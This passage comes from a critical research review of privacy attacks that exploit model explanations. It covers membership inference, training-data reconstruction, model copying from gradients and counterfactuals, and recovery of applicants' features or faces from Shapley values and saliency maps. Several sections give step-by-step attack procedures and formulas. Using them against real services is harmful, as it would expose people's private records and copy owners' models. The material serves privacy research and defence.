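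In the second, the non-members in the final test also came from elsewhere. Ben Hmida and colleagues justify their change by saying that a target model's training and test data could come from different distributions, which suggests that this is what happened. If so, the attack could succeed by recognising the source of a picture, as the blind attacks on language-model benchmarks did by looking for dates.

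The paper doesn't name the source of the foreign images. A blind test on the pictures alone would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include one. The experiment with separate training data doesn't settle it, because it changes only the members.

Some other results make the second interpretation harder to dismiss. On traffic signs, the attack on Integrated Gradients had an almost perfect AUC of 0.995, although Liu and colleagues had found AUCs of about 0.7 with attacks that also used the loss. Ben Hmida and colleagues also retrained their CIFAR-100 model to raise its test accuracy from 45% to 80%. They say the attack's success fell by only 0.2% on average and conclude that the leakage comes mainly from the explanation methods. But their table shows an average fall of about two percentage points, mostly because the attack's success on Grad-CAM++ fell from 18% to 6%. The attack was nearly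 as successful as before on the other methods, but better generalisation would also have little effect on an attack that recognised the source of a picture.

The target models' reported accuracies add to the uncertainty. For all three datasets, the training and test accuracies match, to three decimal places, those that Liu and colleagues published, even though Ben Hmida and colleagues trained on five times as many images and used a different architecture for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, so these figures are a poor guide to how much DeepLeak's models overfitted.

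DeepLeak claims that explanations leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had reported. The results it lists for earlier attacks match those published by Liu and colleagues, who used different models trained on less data, so the comparison does not show which attack is stronger. On CIFAR-100, DeepLeak's figures are lower than Liu and colleagues' for five of the seven explanation methods that both papers tested.

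DeepLeak shows that an attack on attributions alone can have a high TPR at a low FPR under the conditions that Ben Hmida and colleagues created, but not that the attributions caused leakage about individual images. Even if the final test was sound, they ran no attack on predictions with the same changed non-members. An attack on the confidence score might have improved just as much, and then the marginal leakage could be close to zero.

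Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute leakage to explanations being sparse, containing extreme values, and being sensitive to small changes in the input. Their evidence comes from adjusting each method's settings. SHAP, for instance, leaks less when it divides the image into fewer, larger regions, and the Occlusion method leaks less when it covers a larger window at each step. Coarser explanations should leak less whatever the attack detects, because they contain less detail about the model and the image.

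The paper's results are too mixed to support its conclusion that gradient-based methods are the most vulnerable. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the highest TPRs were 45% and 81%, both from Anchors, which uses no gradients. Anchors finds a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same when the rest of the input changes. On CIFAR-100, a gradient-based method had the highest TPR at 48%, and Anchors reached 43%. Occlusion, which also uses no gradients, never exceeded 1.1%.

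The attack was also sensitive to the choice of shadow model. When Ben Hmida and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 shadow model with one of a very different design, the TPR for three explanation methods fell to zero from between 7% and 16%, while for three others it rose slightly. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would not know which result to expect.

### Explanations of language models

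All of these experiments used image classifiers or models of tabular data. No published study appears to have tested whether feature attributions improve membership inference on language models.

Huang and colleagues say they chose images because every pixel is a feature and researchers can scale all images to the same size, which makes the explanations easy to compare. Texts differ in length and have many more possible features, which makes their explanations sparse. An attack based on the variance or norm of an explanation would have to separate the effect of membership from that of text length.

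The closest work they cite is a 2024 attack on open-source language models that uses the size of the model's gradients. It requires the model's weights, which an attacker who only receives explanations from a service doesn't have. It therefore does not show how much more a list of influential words, returned with an answer, would reveal than the answer alone.

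## Experiments on counterfactuals, training examples and surrogate models

The size of the change in a counterfactual explanation, such as $4,000 less debt, roughly measures how far an applicant is from the model's decision boundary. Training tends to push the boundary away from members, so they should on average need larger changes than non-members.

### The distance attack

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presented the first membership inference attack to use algorithmic recourse. The attacker submits a record, receives one counterfactual as recourse, and flags the record as a member of the training set if the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. The attacker needs neither the model's score nor the true outcome. Only declined applicants receive recourse, so the attack cannot test anyone the model approves. A lender's model mostly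 declines people who resemble past defaulters, so the borrowers at risk would mostly be those who defaulted.

Pawelczyk and colleagues built a second version of the attack, based on the offline form of LiRA, that compares each distance with the typical distance for that record. The attacker trains shadow models without the record, generates a counterfactual from each, and fits a normal distribution to the logarithms of the distances.

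Suppose that counterfactuals from models not trained on this borrower typically reduce the debt by $4,000, and that the logarithms of the reductions have a standard deviation of 0.4. The lender's counterfactual reduces it by $9,000, which is log(9,000 / 4,000) / 0.4, or about 2.0, standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. Only about 2% of models not trained on this borrower would give a reduction that large. An attacker aiming for an FPR of 5% would flag the borrower, but one aiming for 1% would not, because the cut-off would then be about $10,100.

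The experiments used neural networks, each trained on 5,000 records, and three methods of generating recourse. The first follows the model's gradient, the second (Growing Spheres) searches at random in ever wider shells around the applicant, and the third (C-CHVAE) searches among the outputs of a generative model. HELOC is a dataset of home-equity credit lines. In the table, the accuracy of checking one prediction comes from Yeom and colleagues' formula, and the last three columns give the best result from any combination of attack and recourse method.

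| Data | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy of checking one prediction | Best accuracy, recourse attacks | Best AUC | Best TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 13 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 58.2% | 51.8% | 0.510 | 1.6% |
| HELOC | 23 | 100% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 0.679 | 5.1% |
| Diabetic patients | 42 | 91.0% | 53.3% | 68.8% | 51.5% | 0.505 | 1.6% |

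On the census and patient data, the attacks barely beat guessing. Their highest TPR was 1.6% on both datasets, out of six results for the census data and four for the patient data, and without error bars these figures could easily be chance. Overfitting does not explain the pattern, because the patient model had the widest generalisation gap of the three. On all three datasets, an attacker who knew the true outcome would probably do better by checking whether the model's prediction was correct. This comparison is approximate because the recourse attacks covered only declined records.

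The attack's best result was a TPR of 5.13% at an FPR of 1%, on HELOC. At those rates, 84% of the flagged records are members if half the candidates are members, but only 5% are if one candidate in a hundred is a member. This result used counterfactuals from C-CHVAE. The attack was designed to flag records whose counterfactuals were unusually distant, but here it worked only after Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the rule and flagged records whose counterfactuals were unusually close.

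Their explanation is that generative models tend to produce outputs that resemble their training data. A member's counterfactual then lies close to the member because the explainer has learned from that person's record. The leak comes from the explainer, so training the lender's model with differential privacy would not stop it. For the two methods that search the input space directly, the best attack results on HELOC were an AUC of 0.589 and a TPR of 3.7%. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) explores the link with generative models by applying attacks on synthetic data to counterfactuals.

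The distance attack did better on artificial data with many features. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 100 to 7,000 features, and the distances of members and non-members differed more as the number of features grew. The likelihood-ratio version of the attack beat attacks that used the loss, until the number of features reached the number of training records.

They take this as a sign that recourse could support strong membership attacks in general. But in logistic regression the score determines the distance to the boundary, so an attacker who sees the score already has nearly all of this information. The advantage must therefore come mainly from how the tests process this information.

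Neural networks provide better evidence because their scores do not determine the distance. With 150 features and the largest network, the distance attack did considerably better than the likelihood-ratio attack on the loss. With 50 features, larger networks did not improve the distance attack. No attack used both the loss and the distance, so it is unknown how much the distance leaks beyond what the loss already reveals, even with 150 features and the largest network.

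### Adding counterfactuals to a shadow-model attack

Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, came closer to measuring marginal leakage by running a shadow-model attack with and without counterfactuals. Their first dataset contains 14,980 brainwave (EEG) readings with 14 features each, and the target model predicts whether the person's eyes are open. The attack's accuracy rose from 58% when the attacker received only the model's probabilities to 77% when the attacker also received a counterfactual for each query.

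The other figures cast doubt on this gain of 19 percentage points. Precision rose only from 70% to 71%, and recall was identical to accuracy in both versions. If precision and recall were calculated in the usual way, 63% of the candidates would have to be members in the first version and 42% in the second, even though both versions attacked the same model. The figures are more likely averages over members and non-members, weighted by the size of each group, because recall averaged in this way always equals accuracy.

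The paper does not give the share of members among the candidates. It used 45% of the records to train the target model, 45% for the shadow models and 10% for validation. If the candidates were the target's training records and the validation records, 82% of them were members, and labeling every candidate a member would have been 82% accurate.

An attack that flagged candidates at random would have an averaged precision of 70%, however many it flagged. Its accuracy would be 58% if it flagged 63% of them and 77% if it flagged 92%. These figures almost exactly match the published results. For a second target model, trained on 77% of the original training records, the same calculation gives a precision of 65%, and Ezzeddine and colleagues report 64% to 65%.

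So the counterfactuals may only have made the attack predict "member" more often, without making it better at telling members from non-members. The TPR at a low FPR, or even the AUC, would show whether this happened, but the paper reports neither. It also leaves out the simple distance attack as a baseline, on the grounds that its performance depends on the counterfactual generator and feature scaling.

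### Boundary distance from one explanation

XposedMIA, the attack that Hamdache and colleagues designed, extends the distance idea to LIME and to images. The service returns a label and an explanation, and the attacker converts the explanation into a distance. For LIME, whose local linear model has coefficients e and an intercept b, the attacker measures how far the record x lies from the line where that model gives a score of 0.5:

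distance = |e · x + b − 0.5| ÷ ‖e‖

Suppose LIME's coefficients are 0.4 for debt and 0.3 for missed payments, and its local score for the application, e · x + b, is 0.9. The length of the coefficient vector is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the distance is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8.

The local score of 0.9 estimates the model's probability for the predicted class, so a lender that hides its scores but returns LIME's coefficients and intercept still discloses an approximate score. This may explain why the attack succeeds where Shokri, Strobel and Zick found no leakage. They used only the variance of the coefficients, which leaves out the intercept and the record's own values. If a service withholds the intercept, the attacker cannot calculate this distance.

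With counterfactuals, the attacker uses the distance between the record and its counterfactual, as Pawelczyk and colleagues did. Hamdache and colleagues tested Growing Spheres, NICE and Wachter's method. NICE starts from the nearest record that receives a different prediction and swaps feature values, while Wachter's method searches by numerical optimisation. The table gives accuracies measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

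| Data (features) | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres | Checking one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases (600) | 85.0% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% | 69.2% |
| Visited locations (446) | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 66.1% |
| Texas hospital stays (6,170) | 64.0% | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% | 65.2% |
| Census income (14) | Close to guessing | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% | Not reported |

On the hospital data, the LIME and NICE attacks did slightly worse than checking whether a single prediction was correct, although that check requires the true outcome. On the purchase data, LIME explained a model trained on a pool of 6,000 records and the counterfactual methods explained one trained on a pool of 10,000, so that row can't be used to compare how much each type of explanation leaks. The census model, the closest to the lender's, leaked almost nothing through any of the explanations.

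The strongest results are well above the single-prediction check, but they do not show that an explanation reveals anything an attacker could not get without it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' noise attack reached 80% to 89% on the first three datasets using labels alone, though with about 10,000 queries per record and on different target models. The explanation clearly saves queries, which matters if the service limits how many each user can send.

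The paper doesn't report a TPR at a low FPR, and each tabular test has only 630 to 700 non-members, too few to measure the TPR reliably at an FPR of 0.1%. Its threshold gives roughly equal error rates on members and non-members, so an accuracy of 95% corresponds to an FPR of about 5%. At those error rates, 68% of the flagged records are members if one candidate in ten is a member, and 16% if one in a hundred is.

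A failed search for a counterfactual can give an attacker a more selective signal. Growing Spheres searches only up to a certain distance, so it fails more often for members, which tend to lie further from the decision boundary. On the purchase data, it failed for 11.3% of members and 1.1% of non-members. These would be the TPR and FPR of an attacker who flagged only the failures as members, without measuring any distance. A lender that tells an applicant it could not find a change that would lead to approval may reveal more about membership than one that suggests a change.

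### The need for known members

In XposedMIA, the attacker sets the threshold using records whose membership they already know, instead of training shadow models. Hamdache and colleagues say that about 30 such records are enough and that about 100 work best. The results in the table used 270 to 300 members and as many non-members, even though the paper's comparison with other attacks counts only 30 calibration queries.

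A separate test supports the claim that a small set is enough. With 30 members and 30 non-members, the attack on Wachter's counterfactuals for the purchase data was 92.8% accurate, about the same as with the full set. With two of each, it recognised 98.8% of members but only 73.6% of non-members.

The harder requirement is knowing some members of the training set. Hamdache and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have contributed data to a jointly trained model or obtained a leaked part of the training set. Both are plausible when a group of hospitals trains a model together. Someone attacking a lender's model could find former borrowers but would not know which of them the lender had included in the training set. A shadow-model attack needs only similar data, which is much easier to get.

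Knowing some members of the training set would also help an attacker who had only predictions. Hamdache and colleagues did not give the same records to an attack that uses the target's labels or scores, so part of XposedMIA's advantage may come from the calibration set rather than the explanations.

Besides fitting the threshold, the attacker uses this set to learn whether members lie further from the boundary or closer to it, and can also use it to choose among several distance measures. The method allows nine measures for tabular counterfactuals, although the reported experiments use straight-line distance. The tests used separate records, so this fitting should not have inflated the results, and the census figures near 50% suggest that it did not. But it makes the known members harder to replace, because an attacker without them would have to guess whether members lie further from the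 boundary or closer to it for a particular model and explainer.

In the image experiments, members were farther from their counterfactuals than non-members with one method and closer with the other. SEDC blurs parts of a picture until the prediction changes. Members needed more blurring than non-members, and the attack was 72.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 65.5% on CIFAR-100. DiVE creates an altered picture with a generative network, and members were closer to these counterfactuals than non-members were. The attack on DiVE was more accurate, at 84.3% on CIFAR-10 and 75.3% on CIFAR-100.

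DiVE's generative network was trained on the target model's training images, 8,100 for CIFAR-10. It probably reproduces those images more faithfully than new ones, which would make members' counterfactuals look more like the originals. If so, the best image result and the best HELOC result have the same cause, which is that the attack detects what the explainer memorised. A service could then avoid much of this leak by training the explainer on public images.

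### Explanations that return training records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick also attacked influence-based examples. The method they tested defines the influence of a training record z on an explained record x as

influence = loss on x without z in training − loss on x with z in training

The service returns the k training records with the largest influence on a prediction, whether positive or negative. A training record usually strongly influences its own prediction, so an attacker can submit a candidate record and check whether it comes back. Any candidate that comes back was in the training data, so the attack has no false positives, but it can miss members that are not returned.

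The experiments used logistic regressions trained on 2,000 census records, the records of 2,000 diabetic patients, or 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish that an existing neural network had converted into 2,048 features. When the service returned five records, 21% of the census records, 63% of the patient records and 24% of the pictures used in training appeared in their own explanations. When it returned only one, the figures were 10%, 33% and 16%.

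These are TPRs at an FPR of zero. The same researchers' attacks using the loss, predictions and gradients had all failed on census and patient data, although against different models, so nearly all of the leakage here comes from the explanation. The share of members revealed falls as the training set grows, but slowly enough that the number revealed still rises.

Researchers call a record's influence on its own loss its self-influence. Gilad Cohen and Raja Giryes designed a membership attack that uses self-influence, but their attacker needs the model's weights to calculate it. A service that provides influence-based explanations calculates it for the attacker.

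Unusual records were more likely to reveal themselves. The table gives the share of each group's members that appeared in their own explanations.

| Data | Group | Share of dataset | One record returned | Five records returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | All pictures | 100% | 16% | 24% |
| Dogs and fish | Pictures with birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% |
| Diabetic patients | All patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
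| Diabetic patients | Children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Diabetic patients | African American patients | 19% | 36% | 66% |
| Census income | Everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Census income | Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Census income | Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| Census income | People under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

The figure for children is based on about four patients in each training set, and the difference for African American patients is small. The last two rows also show that belonging to a minority does not always increase the risk. The census model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 earned that much. Their outcomes are so easy to predict that no single young person has much influence. Exposure seems to depend more on how hard a record is to predict than on the size of the group, which fits the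 weak link with group size that Knolle and colleagues found.

### Rebuilding the training data

An attacker who has no candidate records can still use influence-based explanations to extract training data, because each explanation contains real training records. But a few odd records, especially mislabelled ones, influence predictions almost everywhere, so different queries often return the same records. After 1,000 random queries that returned ten records each, Shokri, Strobel and Zick had recovered less than 2% of the pictures and about 3% of the patient records.

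They then designed an attack that avoids records it has already found:

1. The attacker sends a random query, and the service returns the most influential record with its influence.
2. The attacker sends nearby queries that return the same record, until the answers determine how its influence varies across all possible inputs.
3. The attacker calculates where that influence is zero and sends the next query from there, so that the service returns a different record.

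Each recovered record removes one dimension from the space left to search, so the attack can recover about as many records as there are features. With 2,048 features and 1,800 pictures, it recovered 99.4% of the training set. It recovered about 92 people (4.6% of the records) from the census data, which had 104 features, and about 81 people (4.0%) from the patient data, which had 127. Against the lender's three-feature model, it would recover about three borrowers.

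The attack also needs many queries. The implementation used about one query per feature for each record it recovered, or about 3.7 million for the pictures and fewer than 10,000 for the census data. The service must also return influence values and predictions along with the records.

A simpler method uses each recovered record as the next query. It tends to get stuck in one cluster of records that appear in one another's explanations. The largest cluster averaged 167 census records, 228 patients or 50 pictures, and the attacker usually recovered little more than that. Most census records and pictures never appeared in the explanation of any other training record, so this method could not reach them. The near-complete recovery of the pictures is therefore an exception, made possible by a dataset with more features than records. Even the weaker results disclose dozens or hundreds of complete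 records, far more than any attack on predictions in this literature recovers from such models.

### Published surrogate models

If a lender publishes a surrogate of its model, anyone can download it and query it without limit, and the lender can't see the queries. *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) tests whether such a surrogate leaks more than the model it explains.

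The researchers trained random forests and neural networks on census, bank customer and artificial data, and explained each model with TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from the original training data and additional records, using labels from the original model. They then ran the same attacks on each original model and its tree. In one setting the attacker had similar data with 10% noise, and in the other only randomly generated records.

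The next table gives some results for the shadow-model attack, first on the original model and then on the surrogate. Naretto and colleagues do not report false-positive rates (FPRs), but the change in FPR can be calculated from the other columns because precision ÷ (1 − precision) is proportional to TPR ÷ FPR when both attacks are tested on the same candidates.

| Data and original model | Attacker's data | TPR | Precision | Calculated change in FPR |
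|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, neural network | Similar | 53% → 64% | 79% → 79% | × 1.2 |
| Bank, random forest | Similar | 80% → 85% | 67% → 67% | × 1.1 |
| Bank, neural network | Similar | 25% → 72% | 79% → 65% | × 5.8 |
| Census, random forest | Random | 36% → 77% | 77% → 79% | × 1.9 |
| Census, neural network | Random | 32% → 76% | 70% → 78% | × 1.6 |

Naretto and colleagues conclude that surrogates can increase the privacy risk, mainly because the attacks found more members. In most rows, however, false positives rose almost as fast. An attack that flagged people at random would also find more members if it flagged more people, without becoming more precise. The largest increase in TPR, on the bank's neural network, came with a nearly sixfold increase in FPR, so a flag from the attack on the surrogate was weaker evidence of membership than a flag from the attack on the original model.

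The last row is better evidence that a surrogate can leak more, because precision rose along with the TPR. The attacker in that row is also realistic, with no data similar to the training set. But the improvement depended on the attack and the data. When the attacker had similar data, using surrogates of the bank models raised the TPR of the two label-only attacks by at most four percentage points.

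TREPAN uses the original training data to build its surrogate tree, which gives the surrogate another way to leak. Even if the lender trained its main model with differential privacy, the guarantee would not cover a tree built with the same borrowers' data. A lender could instead build the tree from public or invented applications labelled by the private model. Naretto and colleagues did not test that alternative. They also did not test an attacker with access to both models, which anyone who downloads a surrogate of a live service would have.

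## Experiments on extraction, inversion and attribute inference through explanations

Explanations also help attackers who aren't trying to find out who was in the training data. An attacker might use them to copy the lender's model, which the lender wants to keep secret. Or they might get hold of another applicant's explanation letter and work out that applicant's income from it, even if the applicant's record was never in the training data.

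### Copying a model from its gradients

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a single gradient explanation gives the weights away. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that logistic regression is hardly safer, because

weights = gradient ÷ (p(1 − p))

The lender's logistic model has weights of 3 for missed payments, 1 for debt and −1 for income. An applicant with a default probability of 0.62 receives the gradient (0.71, 0.24, −0.24). Dividing the gradient by 0.62 × 0.38 gives the three weights.

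An attacker who sees only scores could get the same weights by sending three applications and solving three equations, so the gradient saves two queries. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, it saves 783.

Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0), where each of the h hidden units switches on only when its weighted input is positive. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off. The attacker moves along a straight line through the input space and uses binary search to find the points where the gradient jumps. Each jump equals the weights of the unit that switched, up to sign, and the attacker uses a few predictions to determine the signs. The number of queries grows as h log h, regardless of the number of inputs. With predictions alone, the same method needs more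 queries, by a factor roughly equal to the number of inputs. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

For deeper networks, they trained a copy to match the target model's gradients as well as its predictions. The table gives the number of queries needed to reconstruct each model. The convolutional network on MNIST counts as reconstructed when the copy classifies 95% of new digits correctly.

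| Target model | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 1 | 784 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

A gradient query returns far more numbers than a prediction query. Ten gradient queries on digit images return 7,840 numbers, and an attacker who estimated them by changing one pixel at a time would need about 7,850 prediction queries, more than it takes to copy the model from predictions alone. Releasing gradients here mostly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs.

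Gradients save fewer queries when the models are larger. They cut the queries needed to copy VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image networks, by only about ten times, and they helped very little when the attacker copied a VGG11 with a ResNet-18. Oksuz and colleagues describe MEGEX, an attack for someone with no images, which used gradients to cut the queries for a CIFAR-10 model from 20 million to 2.5 million, still enough that most services would notice.

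SmoothGrad explanations were almost as useful as raw gradients for copying a model. Shokri, Strobel and Zick could not infer membership from SmoothGrad explanations, so an explanation that protects the privacy of people in the training data may still leave the owner's model open to copying.

Researchers can measure marginal leakage by query savings, or by fixing the queries and comparing copies made with and without explanations. Oksuz and colleagues single out the DTMEA attack for making this second comparison cleanly, within one attack design. Adding explanations to predictions raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

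### Copying a model from counterfactuals

A counterfactual gives the attacker a second labelled record with every query, and that record lies near the decision boundary. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies of the target model on both the queried records and their counterfactuals. They measured fidelity, the share of new records on which the copy and the target model agree. The table gives their results for a neural network that predicts from the Adult census data whether someone earns more than $50,000.

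| What the attacker knows about the data | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has similar records | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value of each feature is | 86% | 93–94% |
| Knows nothing | 82% | 84–86% |

An ordinary attack that used similar records and 8,059 queries but no counterfactuals reached only 81%. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals help an attacker more than having eight times as many labels would, even if the attacker knows nothing about the data.

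That baseline looks broken. The ordinary copy predicted people's incomes correctly 76.06% of the time, but about 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that gave this answer for everyone would do just as well. Similarly, on a dataset of credit-card customers, the ordinary copy was right 77.86% of the time, and about 78% of the customers did not default. Both copies had probably learned only to give the more common answer. If so, the 84% to 86% in the last row is only slightly better than the accuracy of a copy that ignores its input.

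The third dataset, COMPAS, holds records of criminal defendants in Florida. It gives a fairer comparison because the ordinary copy did learn something there. When the attacker tried several network designs and kept the best, the ordinary copy reached 85% fidelity after 1,192 queries, and the copy trained with counterfactuals reached 92% to 93% after 1,000. Some of that gain may come from having twice as many labelled records.

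The attacker faces a further difficulty because only declined applicants receive recourse. If the lender declines anyone with a debt above $6,000, an applicant who owes $10,000 is told to reduce the debt to $6,000. A copy trained on these two records may place its boundary halfway between them, at $8,000, and approve people whom the lender would decline. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, reduce this error by training the copy to treat counterfactuals as points close to the boundary. An earlier attack, DualCF, uses the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which works only if the service also explains approvals.

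### Exact copies of decision trees

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) recovers decision trees exactly from counterfactual explanations. This works because a tree's prediction changes only at fixed cut-offs in single features, and the nearest counterfactual lies right at a cut-off.

1. The attacker submits the record in the middle of the input space and asks for the nearest record with a different decision.
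2. Wherever the two records differ, the attacker has found a cut-off, and splits the space there.
3. The attacker repeats this inside each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, the tree gives one answer throughout it, and that part is finished.

Suppose that debts range from $0 to $20,000 and the lender's tree approves debts up to $8,000. The attacker submits $10,000 and receives a counterfactual of $8,000. The attacker then queries $4,000 and $14,000, which lie in the ranges on either side of $8,000. Neither query returns a counterfactual within its own range, so the copy is complete after three queries. With decisions alone, finding the cut-off to the nearest dollar would take about 15 queries, and the attacker still could not rule out another cut-off elsewhere.

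In the experiments, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact attack that requires the service to reveal which branch of the tree each record ends in. The new attack also recovered random forests, which combine many trees. But the worst-case number of queries grows quickly as features are added. Khouna and colleagues' formula gives a worst case of 249 queries for a tree with four cut-offs in each of three features, and nearly 20 million for a tree with four cut-offs in each of ten features.

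The attack also assumes that the service returns the exact nearest counterfactual, searches only within whatever region the attacker names, and confirms when none exists there. A lender's recourse page would not normally do this. Attacks that train a copy of the model require less, and in Khouna and colleagues' tests they did better with counterfactuals that were not the nearest, apparently because those were more varied.

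### Using the copy against the training data

Extraction by itself harms only the model's owner, but an attacker can then use the copy to attack the privacy of people in the training data. The lender cannot see or limit queries to the copy, so the attacker can easily run the boundary-distance attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, which needs about 2,500 queries per record. The attacker can also use the copy to compute any gradient or counterfactual that the lender refuses to provide.

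Whether this works depends on what the copy preserves. An exact copy gives the same answer as the target model for every record, so an attack that uses those answers works equally well on either. An approximate copy may not reproduce the answers that reveal membership. For example, a borrower with a high income and no debt may have defaulted, and the lender's model may predict this only because it trained on her record. A copy trained on other people's applications would probably predict that she repaid, which would remove the evidence of her membership. A copy with 93% fidelity could still differ from the target model on most such borrowers.

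Milli, Aïvodji, Khouna and their colleagues did not run membership attacks on their copied models, so their experiments don't show how much membership information the copies retain.

### Recovering an applicant's features from Shapley values

Inversion attacks on explanation letters have a different victim, the person whose record the service explained. In the simplest case they need only arithmetic. Suppose that the lender calculates a credit score by linear regression, with two points for each $1,000 of income, and that the average income is $40,000. An applicant's letter gives income a Shapley value of −20 points. In a linear model with the average as its baseline, the Shapley value is the weight times the distance from the average, so

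−20 = 2 × (income − 40)

income = 40 − 20 ÷ 2 = 30

The applicant earns $30,000. If the letter rounded the value to a whole point, the attacker would still know the income to within $250.

The attacker can learn the weight and the average by applying twice with different incomes. Incomes of $50,000 and $35,000 would receive +20 and −10 points. That is a difference of 30 points over $15,000, so the weight is 2 points per $1,000, and the value reaches zero at the average, $40,000. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can use exact Shapley values to recover the inputs to a linear regression without error. Their results for other models varied with the model and the method of solving for the inputs.

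Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, attacked neural networks, support-vector machines and two kinds of tree ensemble, and considered two attackers. The first has records similar to the victim's, sends them to the service, and trains a neural network to infer features from the Shapley values it returns. The second has no data and sends random records. For each feature in the victim's explanation, this attacker finds at least 30 random records with a similar Shapley value and uses their average value for that feature as the estimate. If those values spread over more than 40% of the feature's range, the attacker makes no estimate.

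After 100 queries, the attacker with similar records was off by about 10% of a feature's range on average. The attacker without data made estimates for roughly 30% of the features or more, with an average error of 14%. Luo and colleagues use "success rate" to mean the share of features for which the attacker makes an estimate, whether or not the estimate is right.

The attacks were compared with random guessing, which is a weak baseline. On the census data, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the trained attack on Shapley values had an average error of 0.077, while guessing the values of a randomly drawn person had an error of 0.193. The best fixed guess is the median, and its error is at least half that of random draws, or 0.097, so the Shapley attack beats any fixed guess. A fixed guess might do as well as the same attack on DeepLIFT, another attribution method, or on LIME, where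 the errors were 0.153 and 0.188.

None of these baselines gives the attacker the victim model's prediction without the explanation, so they don't measure how much the explanation leaks beyond the prediction. That additional leakage is probably large, since one or two probabilities can hardly determine 14 features.

An explanation leaks most about the features that matter most to the model. In an artificial dataset with three informative features and nine noise features, the attack's average error was 4% to 6% for the informative features and 12% to 13% for the noise. This is bad for the lender's applicants, because the model relies on their income and debt, which people would rather keep private.

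The original paper also contained a theorem that motivated the trained attack. Luo and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the theorem, but the measured results do not depend on it.

### What the tests on commercial tools add

Luo and colleagues ran their attacks on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. For models trained on a bank's marketing records, the table gives the share of features that the attacker without data could estimate with 1,000 queries.

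| Model | Google | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| Support-vector machine | 65% | 46% | 47% |
| Random forest | 49% | 42% | 41% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 60% | 34% | 34% |

Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most models, so commercial tools approximate them. Google's tool averaged over at most 50 orders of adding features, and the other two used a regression method. The tests show that these approximations did not add enough noise to hide the inputs, and that an attacker who pays for each query can afford the attack.

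The tests provide less evidence about real companies. Luo and colleagues trained all the models themselves, uploaded them to Google and Microsoft, and ran IBM's software package on their own server. The victims were held-out records from public datasets, and the researchers generated the victims' explanations. A real attacker would have to get an explanation by intercepting a letter, breaking into a database or finding a report that a customer had posted online. The attacker in the tests also received a number for every feature, which is much more information than a letter with only the sentence "declined mainly because of missed payments" would provide.

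Luo and colleagues note that IBM's demonstration and the SHAP software display the feature values next to the explanation, so anyone who obtains such a report can read them without running an attack.

### Rebuilding faces from saliency maps

A saliency map, which marks the pixels that influenced a prediction, can help an attacker reconstruct the image. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered a hypothetical emotion-recognition service, perhaps used to monitor drowsy drivers. The attacker obtains a user's prediction and saliency map and wants to identify the user.

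The attacker sends their own photographs to the service and trains a network to reconstruct them from the predictions and explanation maps it returns. They then give this network the prediction and map for the victim's photograph. To score the result, Zhao and colleagues checked whether a separate face-recognition model could identify the person in the reconstructed picture.

Adding an explanation made identification up to 33 times as accurate as with the prediction alone. The gain was so large partly because the prediction consisted of six emotion probabilities, which contain very little information about who someone is. The paper gives the accuracies only as charts, but the dataset contained roughly 100 people, so if the attack on predictions was no better than random guessing, a 33-fold gain would mean an accuracy of about a third. When the target model was built to recognise 1,000 celebrities,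 its prediction already contained a lot of information about identity, and the explanation raised accuracy by a factor of only 2.4.

The amount of leakage also depended on the type of explanation. The gradient multiplied by the input leaked most, followed by Grad-CAM and then the plain gradient. This order makes sense because multiplying by the input puts the picture itself into the explanation. Providing a separate Grad-CAM map for each possible emotion leaked more than providing one.

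Zhao and colleagues also attacked services that return no explanation. The attack network first generated a plausible explanation map from the prediction, guided by the attacker's own model, and then reconstructed the face from both the prediction and the map. Accuracy rose by up to 2.15 times, and in tests across several datasets, the results were close to those with real maps. They argue that explanations therefore pose a risk even to services that do not offer them.

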